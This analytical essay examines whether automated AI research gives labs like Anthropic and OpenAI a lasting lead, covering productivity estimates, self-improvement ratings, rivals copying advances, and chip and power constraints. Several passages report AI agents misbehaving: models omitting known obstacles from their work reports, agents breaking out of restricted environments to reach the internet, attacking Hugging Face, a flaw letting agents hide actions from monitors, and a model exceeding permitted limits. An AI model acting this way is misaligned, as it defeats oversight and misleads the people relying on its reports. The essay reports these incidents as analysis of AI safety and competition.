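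Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in the staff survey behind the fourfold productivity estimate. In March 2026, it asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, counting only projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat less than fourfold, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

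The survey also compares the newest model with no AI, rather than with the previous year's model. If the same people were already twice as productive with the older model, the newer one only doubled their output again. A loop in which each model helps to build the next depends on that smaller gain.

### Speed-ups, experiments and judgement

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

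The rise from 3 to 52 shows that newer models are much better at this kind of optimisation, where the goal is fixed and a program can score every attempt. It doesn't let Anthropic train its real models 52 times as fast, because the size of the speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and engineers have presumably removed most of the obvious waste from the code that trains Claude.

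Claude has also worked on a more open-ended problem, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined agent time, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment.

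Anthropic adds that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. That is a serious limitation for self-improvement, since a discovery helps build the next model only if it works at that scale.

Researchers also have to decide what to try next, and the evidence on this is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took an unproductive detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

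Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Nobody knows in advance which kind of moment they face. If both kinds were equally common, a model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would make the better choice 42% of the time, so a lab that let it make every decision would lose more than it gained.

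In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader index, which estimated that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise this work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and they may be too generous to work done by other copies of Claude. Independent researchers could check this by rating a sample of the same work.

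Even if the 26% figure is accurate, the speedup depends on how much time Claude saves researchers, so 26% can't be read directly as a speedup. If the work that Claude now leads used to take up 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if supervising Claude took time, and larger if Claude also sped up the work that people still lead.

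### Agent-hours at OpenAI

By OpenAI's count, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked until June 2026. By mid-August, it counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. A researcher would reach that ratio by running four agents for a little over six hours each per day. Time an agent spends on a dead end counts the same as time it spends fixing an important bug.

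Spending has grown quickly too. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and each researcher in the top tenth used more than $7,000. By the November update, the median had reached $2,400. OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents useful, but they don't pay for the tokens themselves, so the amounts are weak evidence of what the work is worth.

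OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since it began tracking this in January 2025. The number rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI's compute also grew considerably over the same period. More chips would have allowed more experiments even without better agents.

The clearest sign that AI saves time is in technical support. Researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of OpenAI's main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has absorbed those requests. Attendance also fell at the office hours several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. A researcher who can use an agent to fix a problem doesn't have to wait for a colleague, and the colleague can do other work.

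OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a classification from Epoch AI. In January 2026, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were writing more of that code and doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share.

Agents' success rates also rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If the omitted tasks failed more often than the rest, the published success rates are too high.

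On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a required success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of research tasks lasting only two to four hours. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

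### OpenAI's self-improvement rating

OpenAI also rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists self-improvement as one of three tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. In general, a model is rated High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones.

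Under the 2025 framework's separate levels for self-improvement, a model is High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Only the Critical level describes how fast models improve. It requires fully automated AI research, and one sign of that would be a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months.

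OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rated none of the three GPT-5.6 models High for self-improvement. OpenAI had nevertheless claimed an example of it, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three, carried out post-training (the stages after the main training run) on the smaller Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol found training settings, selected chips and ran the training script after a brief prompt. An OpenAI employee, Jason Liu, later qualified the claim. Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal self-improvement benchmark.

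The first released model to reach High was GPT-6.2 Astra, in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) of 17 November. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach it. OpenAI limits its claim to models it has released, so an internal model may have reached High earlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's description of five tests:

| Test | What the model has to do |
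|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program for an OpenAI chip that gives the same output as a reference version, but faster |
| NanoGPT | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model at a specified task, with limited time and compute |
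| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on data from a competition and make predictions about new examples |

OpenAI treats the debugging and chip tests as an initial stage and the other three as a secondary stage. In all five tests, someone has already chosen the goal, and OpenAI can check the result. A model could do very well on them and still have poor judgement about which research to pursue.

Mowshowitz calls the improvement on NanoGPT "a huge jump". He thinks the tests are good enough only when combined with experience of using the model internally, and he wants OpenAI to explain why some scores fell. OpenAI has also changed its tests, which makes it difficult to compare results over longer periods. OpenAI's December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 listed four self-improvement tests, of which only MLE-Bench remains, in a revised form.

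The two GPT-6.2 models are much closer on general measures of capability than on the rating. On OpenAI's own version of the ECI, Sol is only slightly behind Astra. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, Sol comes within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A lab might therefore get most of the benefit on routine coding from Sol and use Astra for harder research tasks.

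According to the card, both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports on finished work, which could slow research down. A researcher who relies on such a report may build on a result that doesn't hold. OpenAI lists misleading accounts of experiments among the ways a model could corrupt later research. If people can't trust the reports, they have to spend more time checking them, and more agents produce more reports to check.

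### Results from outside the labs

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' original authors judged the resulting research and rejected it in both cases. The agents did all the engineering themselves, so their failure is hard to blame on coding ability. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. However, two cases are very few, and authors may prefer their own approach to a question.

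Owen (2026), writing for Epoch AI, reaches the same conclusion in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Early results from a new test called InnovationEval suggest that AI can't yet automate AI R&D. Agents that can't replace researchers may still make them much more productive by saving them time.

Anthropic would reply that labs rarely need original research. Favaro and Clark argue that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, they say, most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is already good at that kind of work. On this view, an agent only has to find many small improvements, not write a paper that experts would accept.

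The history of algorithmic efficiency counts against this argument. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of the gain came from two changes, one of them the transformer. If that pattern continues, automating the search for small improvements would speed up a lab's everyday work but would not produce most of the long-run gain. The argument is stronger over a year or two, because there may be no such breakthrough in that time and rivals would then compete mainly on small improvements.

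Even on small improvements, models don't yet match the best human work. Prime Intellect let 18 models work on a version of the NanoGPT contest and measured how much of the gap to the human record each closed. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7%, Claude Opus 5 53.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9% and GPT-5.5 8.1%. Fable 5 made about half of its progress in the first day and needed almost eight more days for the rest. Some models ran for less than a day, so the ranking partly reflects how long each model ran.

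This is compatible with Anthropic's exercise, in which Claude did far better than a skilled person, because that person had only four to eight hours and started with code that left plenty of room for improvement. The NanoGPT contest record is the best that people have achieved in public competition. A frontier lab's training code is more like the contest's code, because skilled engineers have already worked on it for years.

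### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Suppose writing code takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes that part eight times as fast. The coding now takes 5% of the original time and the rest still takes 60%, so the project finishes about 1.5 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the project would still be only about 1.7 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the stages of a project instead of a team of agents.

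Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and its staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of agent use.

Agent-hours are also hard to convert into research. Suppose labour is a third of research effort, as in one of Cunningham and colleagues' calculations, and an agent-hour is worth as much as a human hour. Adding 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday then multiplies labour by 4.1 and research effort by 1.6. If an agent-hour is worth a tenth of a human hour, effort rises by 9%. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of what an agent-hour is worth, so its figure is compatible with either result.

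The average value of an agent-hour probably falls as use grows. A researcher with one agent will give it the most useful job available, but a researcher with ten will also hand out jobs that weren't worth doing before, like some of Claude's 800 fixes. So total agent time can triple while its benefit rises much less.

Compute also limits the benefit. OpenAI accidentally provided some evidence of this in August 2026, when it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons. In the week after 7 August, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. OpenAI assigned 17.2% more chips to work on other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of these chips, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

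OpenAI's researchers therefore had other experiments ready to run almost immediately, as one would expect if many of their ideas had been waiting for chips. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some of the replacement experiments may have been worth much less than the ones they replaced. But if chips are already scarce, agents that propose and code more experiments will mostly lengthen the queue, unless they also choose better experiments.

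Anthropic is also trying to automate code review, which could move the bottleneck elsewhere. It calculated that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents before they did any damage. That would usefully reduce human work, but it would have missed the other two-thirds. Favaro and Clark argue that AI would bring compounding acceleration even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well, because each person could direct far more work.

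The argument explains why a lab would become faster, but not why it would keep accelerating. Once choosing research directions takes up nearly all of a lab's research time, a better coding model adds almost no speed. Further acceleration would need models that also improve those choices or help people make them more quickly.

### How much faster is the lab as a whole?

The broadest estimates of the speedup are much lower than the figures for code and agent-hours. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress due to AI. Consistent with this, METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, most of it due to AI. If AI accounts for at least half of the extra 0.9, it has made progress at Anthropic between about 1.45 and 1.9 times as fast.

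These estimates can also be reconciled with the staff survey. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a 59% rise in total research effort, which falls inside that range, but their inputs are so uncertain that the agreement may be a coincidence.

Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but sees no sign of runaway acceleration. He argues that the labs' impressive figures come with sharply diminishing returns, and that labs need exponentially more resources just to keep up their current pace. Better AI may be one of those resources. He also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

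The AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls a similar idea "lossy self-improvement". Models help build better models, but part of the gain is lost. Burtsev's reproduction number also allows for this loss.

Even if Naam is right, AI could decide which lab leads. Suppose research becomes harder every year and AI adds just enough effort to keep a lab's progress steady. A rival that couldn't use AI in its research would slow down, and the first lab would pull ahead. Steady progress is therefore evidence against an intelligence explosion, but not against the claim that automated research gives a lab an advantage over competitors that lack it.

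### The slope of the capability index

If AI research agents were speeding up progress across the industry, the best ECI score should have started to rise faster once labs adopted them. Epoch AI found a speedup, but it came too early for agents to have caused most of it. The best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than the earlier rate of about 8. That change came ten months before Anthropic launched Claude Code and more than two years before OpenAI's agents began to work more hours than its staff.

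The rate has not clearly changed again since then. Epoch AI's later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The difference is too small to mean much, especially since the second figure depends on only two models.

It may also be too early to see an effect. OpenAI's median researcher made only modest use of agents at the start of 2026, and a discovery has to go through testing and training before it appears in a released model. Most of the work behind the models of September 2026 probably took place before agents were so widely used. Releases in 2027 will be a better test, although labs will also have more chips by then, which could explain a steeper slope.

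Anthropic's own ECI trend has become steeper, and people disagree about why. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the index, but in November 2026 Epoch AI's scores put Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra almost level. Mowshowitz thinks there is at least some chance that the trend steepened because Anthropic was catching up in capabilities and resources while shifting its focus. A lab that is behind can improve faster than the leader for a while by getting more chips or adopting methods that already work elsewhere. METR, by contrast, concluded that most of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, but it is difficult to separate the two causes inside one growing company.

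The next few releases should help settle the disagreement, because Anthropic no longer has a leader to catch up with. If its earlier gains came mostly from catching up, its scores should now rise at about the same rate as OpenAI's. If they came mostly from automated research that OpenAI can't match, Anthropic should pull ahead. If automated research sped up both companies equally, neither would pull ahead, and the only sign would be scores rising faster across the whole industry.

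## Whether a lead from self-improvement would last

Automated research could speed up one lab without putting it further ahead if its rivals soon get the same methods and tools. The self-improvement account therefore depends on premise 3, that the gain stays with the lab that made it.

In a 2023 pitch deck obtained by TechCrunch, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" (TechCrunch, quoted in AIwire, 2023). Slashdot's extract from the same TechCrunch report, *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, adds that Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the best then available and expected to spend a billion dollars on it over 18 months. "Anyone" may have meant only newcomers, but investors would have had less reason to pay for a lead that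 OpenAI and Google could close.

In July 2026, Alberto revived the claim in *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* under the name "escape velocity", the point after which each model speeds up the making of the next. Alberto argued that Google had missed the start of this process but might still win by another route. Two months later, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 53 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, level with GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class had scored 30, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

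Google seemed out of the race, then caught up with OpenAI in a single release. But it is one of the richest companies in the world and makes its own chips, so its recovery is weak evidence that a smaller lab could do the same.

### Who has held the lead

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at a little over three months. From February 2024 to early July 2026, the lead changed 17 times and the median model led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

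Those figures count models, so a company that beats its own record adds to the total. Epoch AI's scores from August 2025 to June 2026 show how much difference this makes:

| New record holder | Company | Released | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | October 2025 | 150.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 153.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 2025 | 154.7 |
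| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | 157.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.3 |

On these scores, OpenAI held the record for all but 23 days of that period, but its margins were thin. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and scored 0.3 points less, and Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro in June. The confidence intervals for these scores are 9 to 12 points wide, so nobody can be sure that the record holder was the best model.

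Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, counts only changes in the lead from one lab to another. There were 12 between March 2023 and November 2026, or roughly one every three months since GPT-4 lost the lead. Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in November, with a score of 174.

Open-weight models were an average of about three months behind the leading models in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 ECI points. Tests of narrower skills show longer lags, of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly. These tests cover different abilities, so they don't prove that the overall gap has widened.

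Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Chinese developers have stayed this close with far less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If followers had to rediscover everything through their own experiments, they would probably be much further behind.

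### A lead in time and a lead in capability

At 15 ECI points a year, a 2-point lead equals about seven weeks. That conversion changes with the pace. A follower three months behind trails by 3.75 points at 15 points a year. If both labs speed up to 30 points a year and the follower stays three months behind, it trails by 7.5 points, and customers see a gap twice as large.

scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* also distinguishes two ways to measure the delay. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to get where the leader is now. Suppose two labs each gain 15 points a year, with the leader three months ahead. If the leader doubles its pace to 30 points a year while the follower stays at 15, the leader will be 18.75 points ahead a year later. The backward-looking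 gap will then be seven and a half months, and the forward-looking gap will be fifteen months if the follower's pace doesn't change.

Published lags usually measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, because estimating how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level requires a forecast. If one lab began to pull away, published lags would therefore understate how long a follower would need to catch up.

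Estimates of the lag also depend on which test one uses. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared each open model with the first closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis index. By this method Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, because it matched GPT-5.4, although the best closed model scored nine points higher. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 scored 152.7, a level that Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier. Epoch AI's averages for open models, a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months, are not quite consistent with each other either. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the frontier since September 2024, a gap of 8 points is nearly seven months.

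The same delay leaves a lab further behind when progress is faster. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has modelled what would happen if the recent speed-up at Anthropic came from a self-reinforcing loop. According to Globaia, 2027 would in that case bring as much progress as four to five years at the old pace. A lab three months behind would trail by 15 to 19 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

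### The fast-follower argument

Parker Whitfill, who estimated with Wu how well labour replaces compute and later worked on METR's Anthropic investigation, has argued that self-improvement may not protect a leader at all. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which helps to train GPT-7, which helps to train GPT-8. A rival that buys access to GPT-8 then has the same automated researcher as OpenAI and can use it to build its own GPT-9, without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

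This saves the rival more money than time. OpenAI still has GPT-8 first and can start on GPT-9 first. But if the advantage from self-improvement comes from having a model that is better at AI research, selling competitors access to that model gives most of the advantage away.

The obvious reply is that a lab can keep its best model to itself. How much this helps depends on how long the lab waits. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each ECI point made research about 9% more productive, or 3% if labour is only a third of research effort. At 15 points a year, those estimates imply:

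| Time the lab withholds its model | Lead in points | Extra research productivity at 9% a point | At 3% a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 0.5 | 5% | 2% |
| 4 months | 5 | 54% | 16% |
| 12 months | 15 | 264% | 56% |

Google restricted Argon to selected users for thirteen days, from 30 September until its general release on 13 October, according to Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). Anthropic has held models back for longer. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that selected partners used the model to find and fix software bugs before its public release.

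By these figures, a lab that withheld a model for a year would gain a large advantage but lose a year of sales. Withholding also works only if no competitor offers a similar model. When several labs are within weeks of each other, a follower can rent the best model that any of them sells.

Open-weight models further limit the leaders' advantage because nobody can withdraw them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. If every closed lab stopped selling to competitors, a follower could still run these models on its own chips. At 8 points behind, its research would be about half as productive as the leader's on the 9% estimate, and about four-fifths as productive on the 3% estimate.

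A lab could instead sell its models but forbid rivals to use them for AI research. That would be hard to enforce, because an engineer fixing a training script at a rival lab looks much like any other programmer. Price is a more reliable barrier. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of its agents a day at list prices. A rival whose 1,000 researchers each used that much would pay OpenAI about $600 million over 250 working days, while OpenAI runs the same agents at cost.

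### How advances spread

The rise of reasoning models is the best recent test of whether a lab can keep a breakthrough to itself. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. Epoch AI found that non-reasoning models have since improved by only 6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), less than half the frontier's pace. OpenAI hid its reasoning models' full chains of thought, partly so that competitors couldn't train on them.

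The method more than doubled the pace of progress, but it kept OpenAI ahead for about six and a half months at most. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which Epoch AI describes as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. At the end of March, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 on the ECI. Google and DeepSeek may have worked out much of the method independently rather than copying it, but a leader loses its advantage either way.

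Distillation is the cheapest way to copy a model. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn how it works. At 10,000 tokens per answer, 100,000 answers would cost $10,000 at Argon's introductory price. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, told Fast Company that the leaders' protection against competitors is shrinking.

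But distillation alone leaves a follower at or below the level of the model it copies. It also doesn't reveal how the leader made that model, so the follower still needs methods for building a better one. It can get those methods by hiring the leader's researchers.

Anthropic is the clearest example of what departing staff can do. Former senior employees of OpenAI founded it in 2021, and five years later its best model nearly matched OpenAI's. Staff still move between labs. In 2026 Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, joined an Anthropic team that teaches Claude to improve the first stage of its successor's training, according to Alberto. Automation could make staff moves less important, because a lab that hands more of its work to AI will have fewer people who understand how all of that work fits together.

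The biggest advances used to spread through publication. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the better rule for dividing compute in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues credit these two advances with most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency. A lab that found an equally valuable method today would probably keep it secret. According to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its investigation, arguing that publishing it could speed up other developers. Anthropic evidently considers its methods valuable, but we can't infer from this how long they will stay secret.

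Theft could bypass all these defences. A stolen copy of a model would give a rival an automated researcher without waiting for a release or paying for tokens, though the rival would still need chips to run it. A stolen training recipe would be more useful in the long run, because the rival could improve on it. The AI Futures Project thinks China could probably steal such a recipe and follow within a few months. Recent security tests make this forecast easier to believe. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of restricted research environments and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI has told the two organisations that it has fixed the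 flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither has verified this.

### When a lead would grow

In a simple model, the size of the lead depends heavily on how fast the follower copies. Suppose the leader improves by 30 points a year and the follower's own research adds 15. The follower also gains from copying, and gains more when it is further behind because there is more to copy. The gap widens until copying adds another 15 points a year, and then stops growing.

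| Time copying alone would take to halve the gap | Eventual gap | The same gap as a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 points | 2 months |
| 6 months | 11 points | 4 months |
| 12 months | 22 points | 9 months |
| Copying is impossible | No limit | No limit |

If a follower can copy the leader's advances, the leader can be twice as fast for years without the gap continuing to grow. For the gap to keep growing, copying has to stop almost completely, or the leader has to keep accelerating while the follower doesn't. Continued acceleration requires a self-improvement loop strong enough to sustain itself, which is more than the current evidence supports. The follower must also lack such a loop, either because it can't get a comparable AI researcher or because it has too little compute for the experiments.

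Anthropic and OpenAI offer a rough test. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace rose from about 15 points a year to 29 after October 2025. In December 2025, OpenAI's best score was about 5 points above Anthropic's. If Anthropic had then gained 29 points a year and OpenAI 15, Anthropic would have led by about 8 points by mid-November 2026, but their best models were almost level at that point.

The comparison is imprecise because METR used Anthropic's own version of the index and included unreleased models. Anthropic's internal lead may therefore be larger than its lead in released products. But OpenAI's public scores also rose by more than 15 points a year over this period, so Anthropic probably wasn't the only lab to speed up. OpenAI might have copied Anthropic, automated its own research or used more compute.

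### Leads given up on purpose

A lab can also lose ground by pausing its work. OpenAI paused twice in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September, after the delay, and said it was ready to slow down again if it couldn't guarantee enough control.

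OpenAI stopped again later that month, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the company halted reinforcement learning and also internal use of its frontier models. Both resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was permitted to do. OpenAI still sold the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, but its customers got no new top model until GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

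Together, the two pauses lasted 25 days. If OpenAI had made no progress in that time, it would have lost about one ECI point at a rate of 15 points a year, or two at 30. The true loss was probably smaller, since neither pause stopped all research. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra-class models in August, it moved most of the idle chips to other models within a week. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI's next flagship by two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October Astra would have come out. The delay hurt OpenAI's public position, but the company may still have learned from the model it didn't release.

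OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. On 4 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in second place, and Meta was the third-ranked lab (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google drew level with OpenAI on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, and passed it in November with Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI then returned to second place. On the newest version of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 60 (Mynavi News, *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上*, 2026).

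On this index, OpenAI fell one place for a few weeks at most. The pauses may not have caused even that drop, because Google must have trained most of Argon before the September pause began. OpenAI also claims first place on several tests of professional and scientific work. In its own comparison on one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at a twentieth of the cost.

Pauses will set labs back further if the labs automate more of their research. When people do most of the work, they can go on planning and analysing while training stops. The September pause covered internal use of OpenAI's frontier models, so the company also couldn't use its best models for research. If progress in 2027 were four to five times as fast as the old pace, 25 lost days would mean four to five ECI points of lost progress, more than the margin by which any model in the table of record holders took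 the lead.

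## Industrial scale: chips, power and capital

Rivals can copy a research method within months, but matching a data centre takes money, chips and electricity. Industrial scale is a company's capacity to finance, build, power and fill data centres faster than its competitors. Speed matters because those competitors are also growing. OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI. A lab that matched OpenAI at the end of 2023 and then stopped building would have been drawing about a tenth as much power as OpenAI by the end of 2025.

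### From capital to a working cluster

AI labs need capital first because suppliers want commitments long before the capacity exists. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It loses customers to competitors if it buys too little, and its revenue may not cover the bill if it buys too much. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei plans around a pessimistic growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that the company can still pay.

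By late 2026, even the richest builders were spending more than their businesses brought in. Amazon, Google and Meta had a combined shortfall of $45.2 billion in the third quarter, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. A year earlier, they had $36.4 billion left over. In a November survey of fund managers cited in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 52% expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

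Chips are the next constraint. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel breaks the yearly growth of AI compute into three factors: better chips (1.4-fold), new factories (1.2-fold), and production lines that switch from phones and other devices to AI (1.8-fold). These multiply to about threefold growth a year. The switch can't go on for long, because AI already takes 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre production, and Patel expects that to reach 86% by the end of 2027. Without the switch, growth would fall to about 1.7-fold a year, and he expects the supply of ASML's machines to limit new factories until at least 2030.

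Labs also have to wait for the chips they order. Anthropic (2026) signed an agreement with Google and Broadcom in April for several gigawatts of TPUs, the first of which arrive in 2027. AI chips need stacks of fast memory too, and Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, warned in March 2026 of an enormous shortage. New memory plants take years to build, so higher prices can't end a shortage quickly.

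Buildings can take longer to deliver than chips. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Meta will begin paying rent on new data centres in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) modelled what would happen if each tenfold increase in a lab's compute added a year to the lead time. A cluster that would arrive around 2030 under a simple projection would then arrive around 2035.

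Since March, when Dylan Patel argued that electricity wouldn't hold back the United States, the harder problem has been getting permission to build and connect data centres. Local opposition disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres*. In the November elections, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, according to a CNBC count cited in *OpenAI оплатит электричество своих дата-центров* (2026). The incoming governor of Texas wants an immediate moratorium on new sites.

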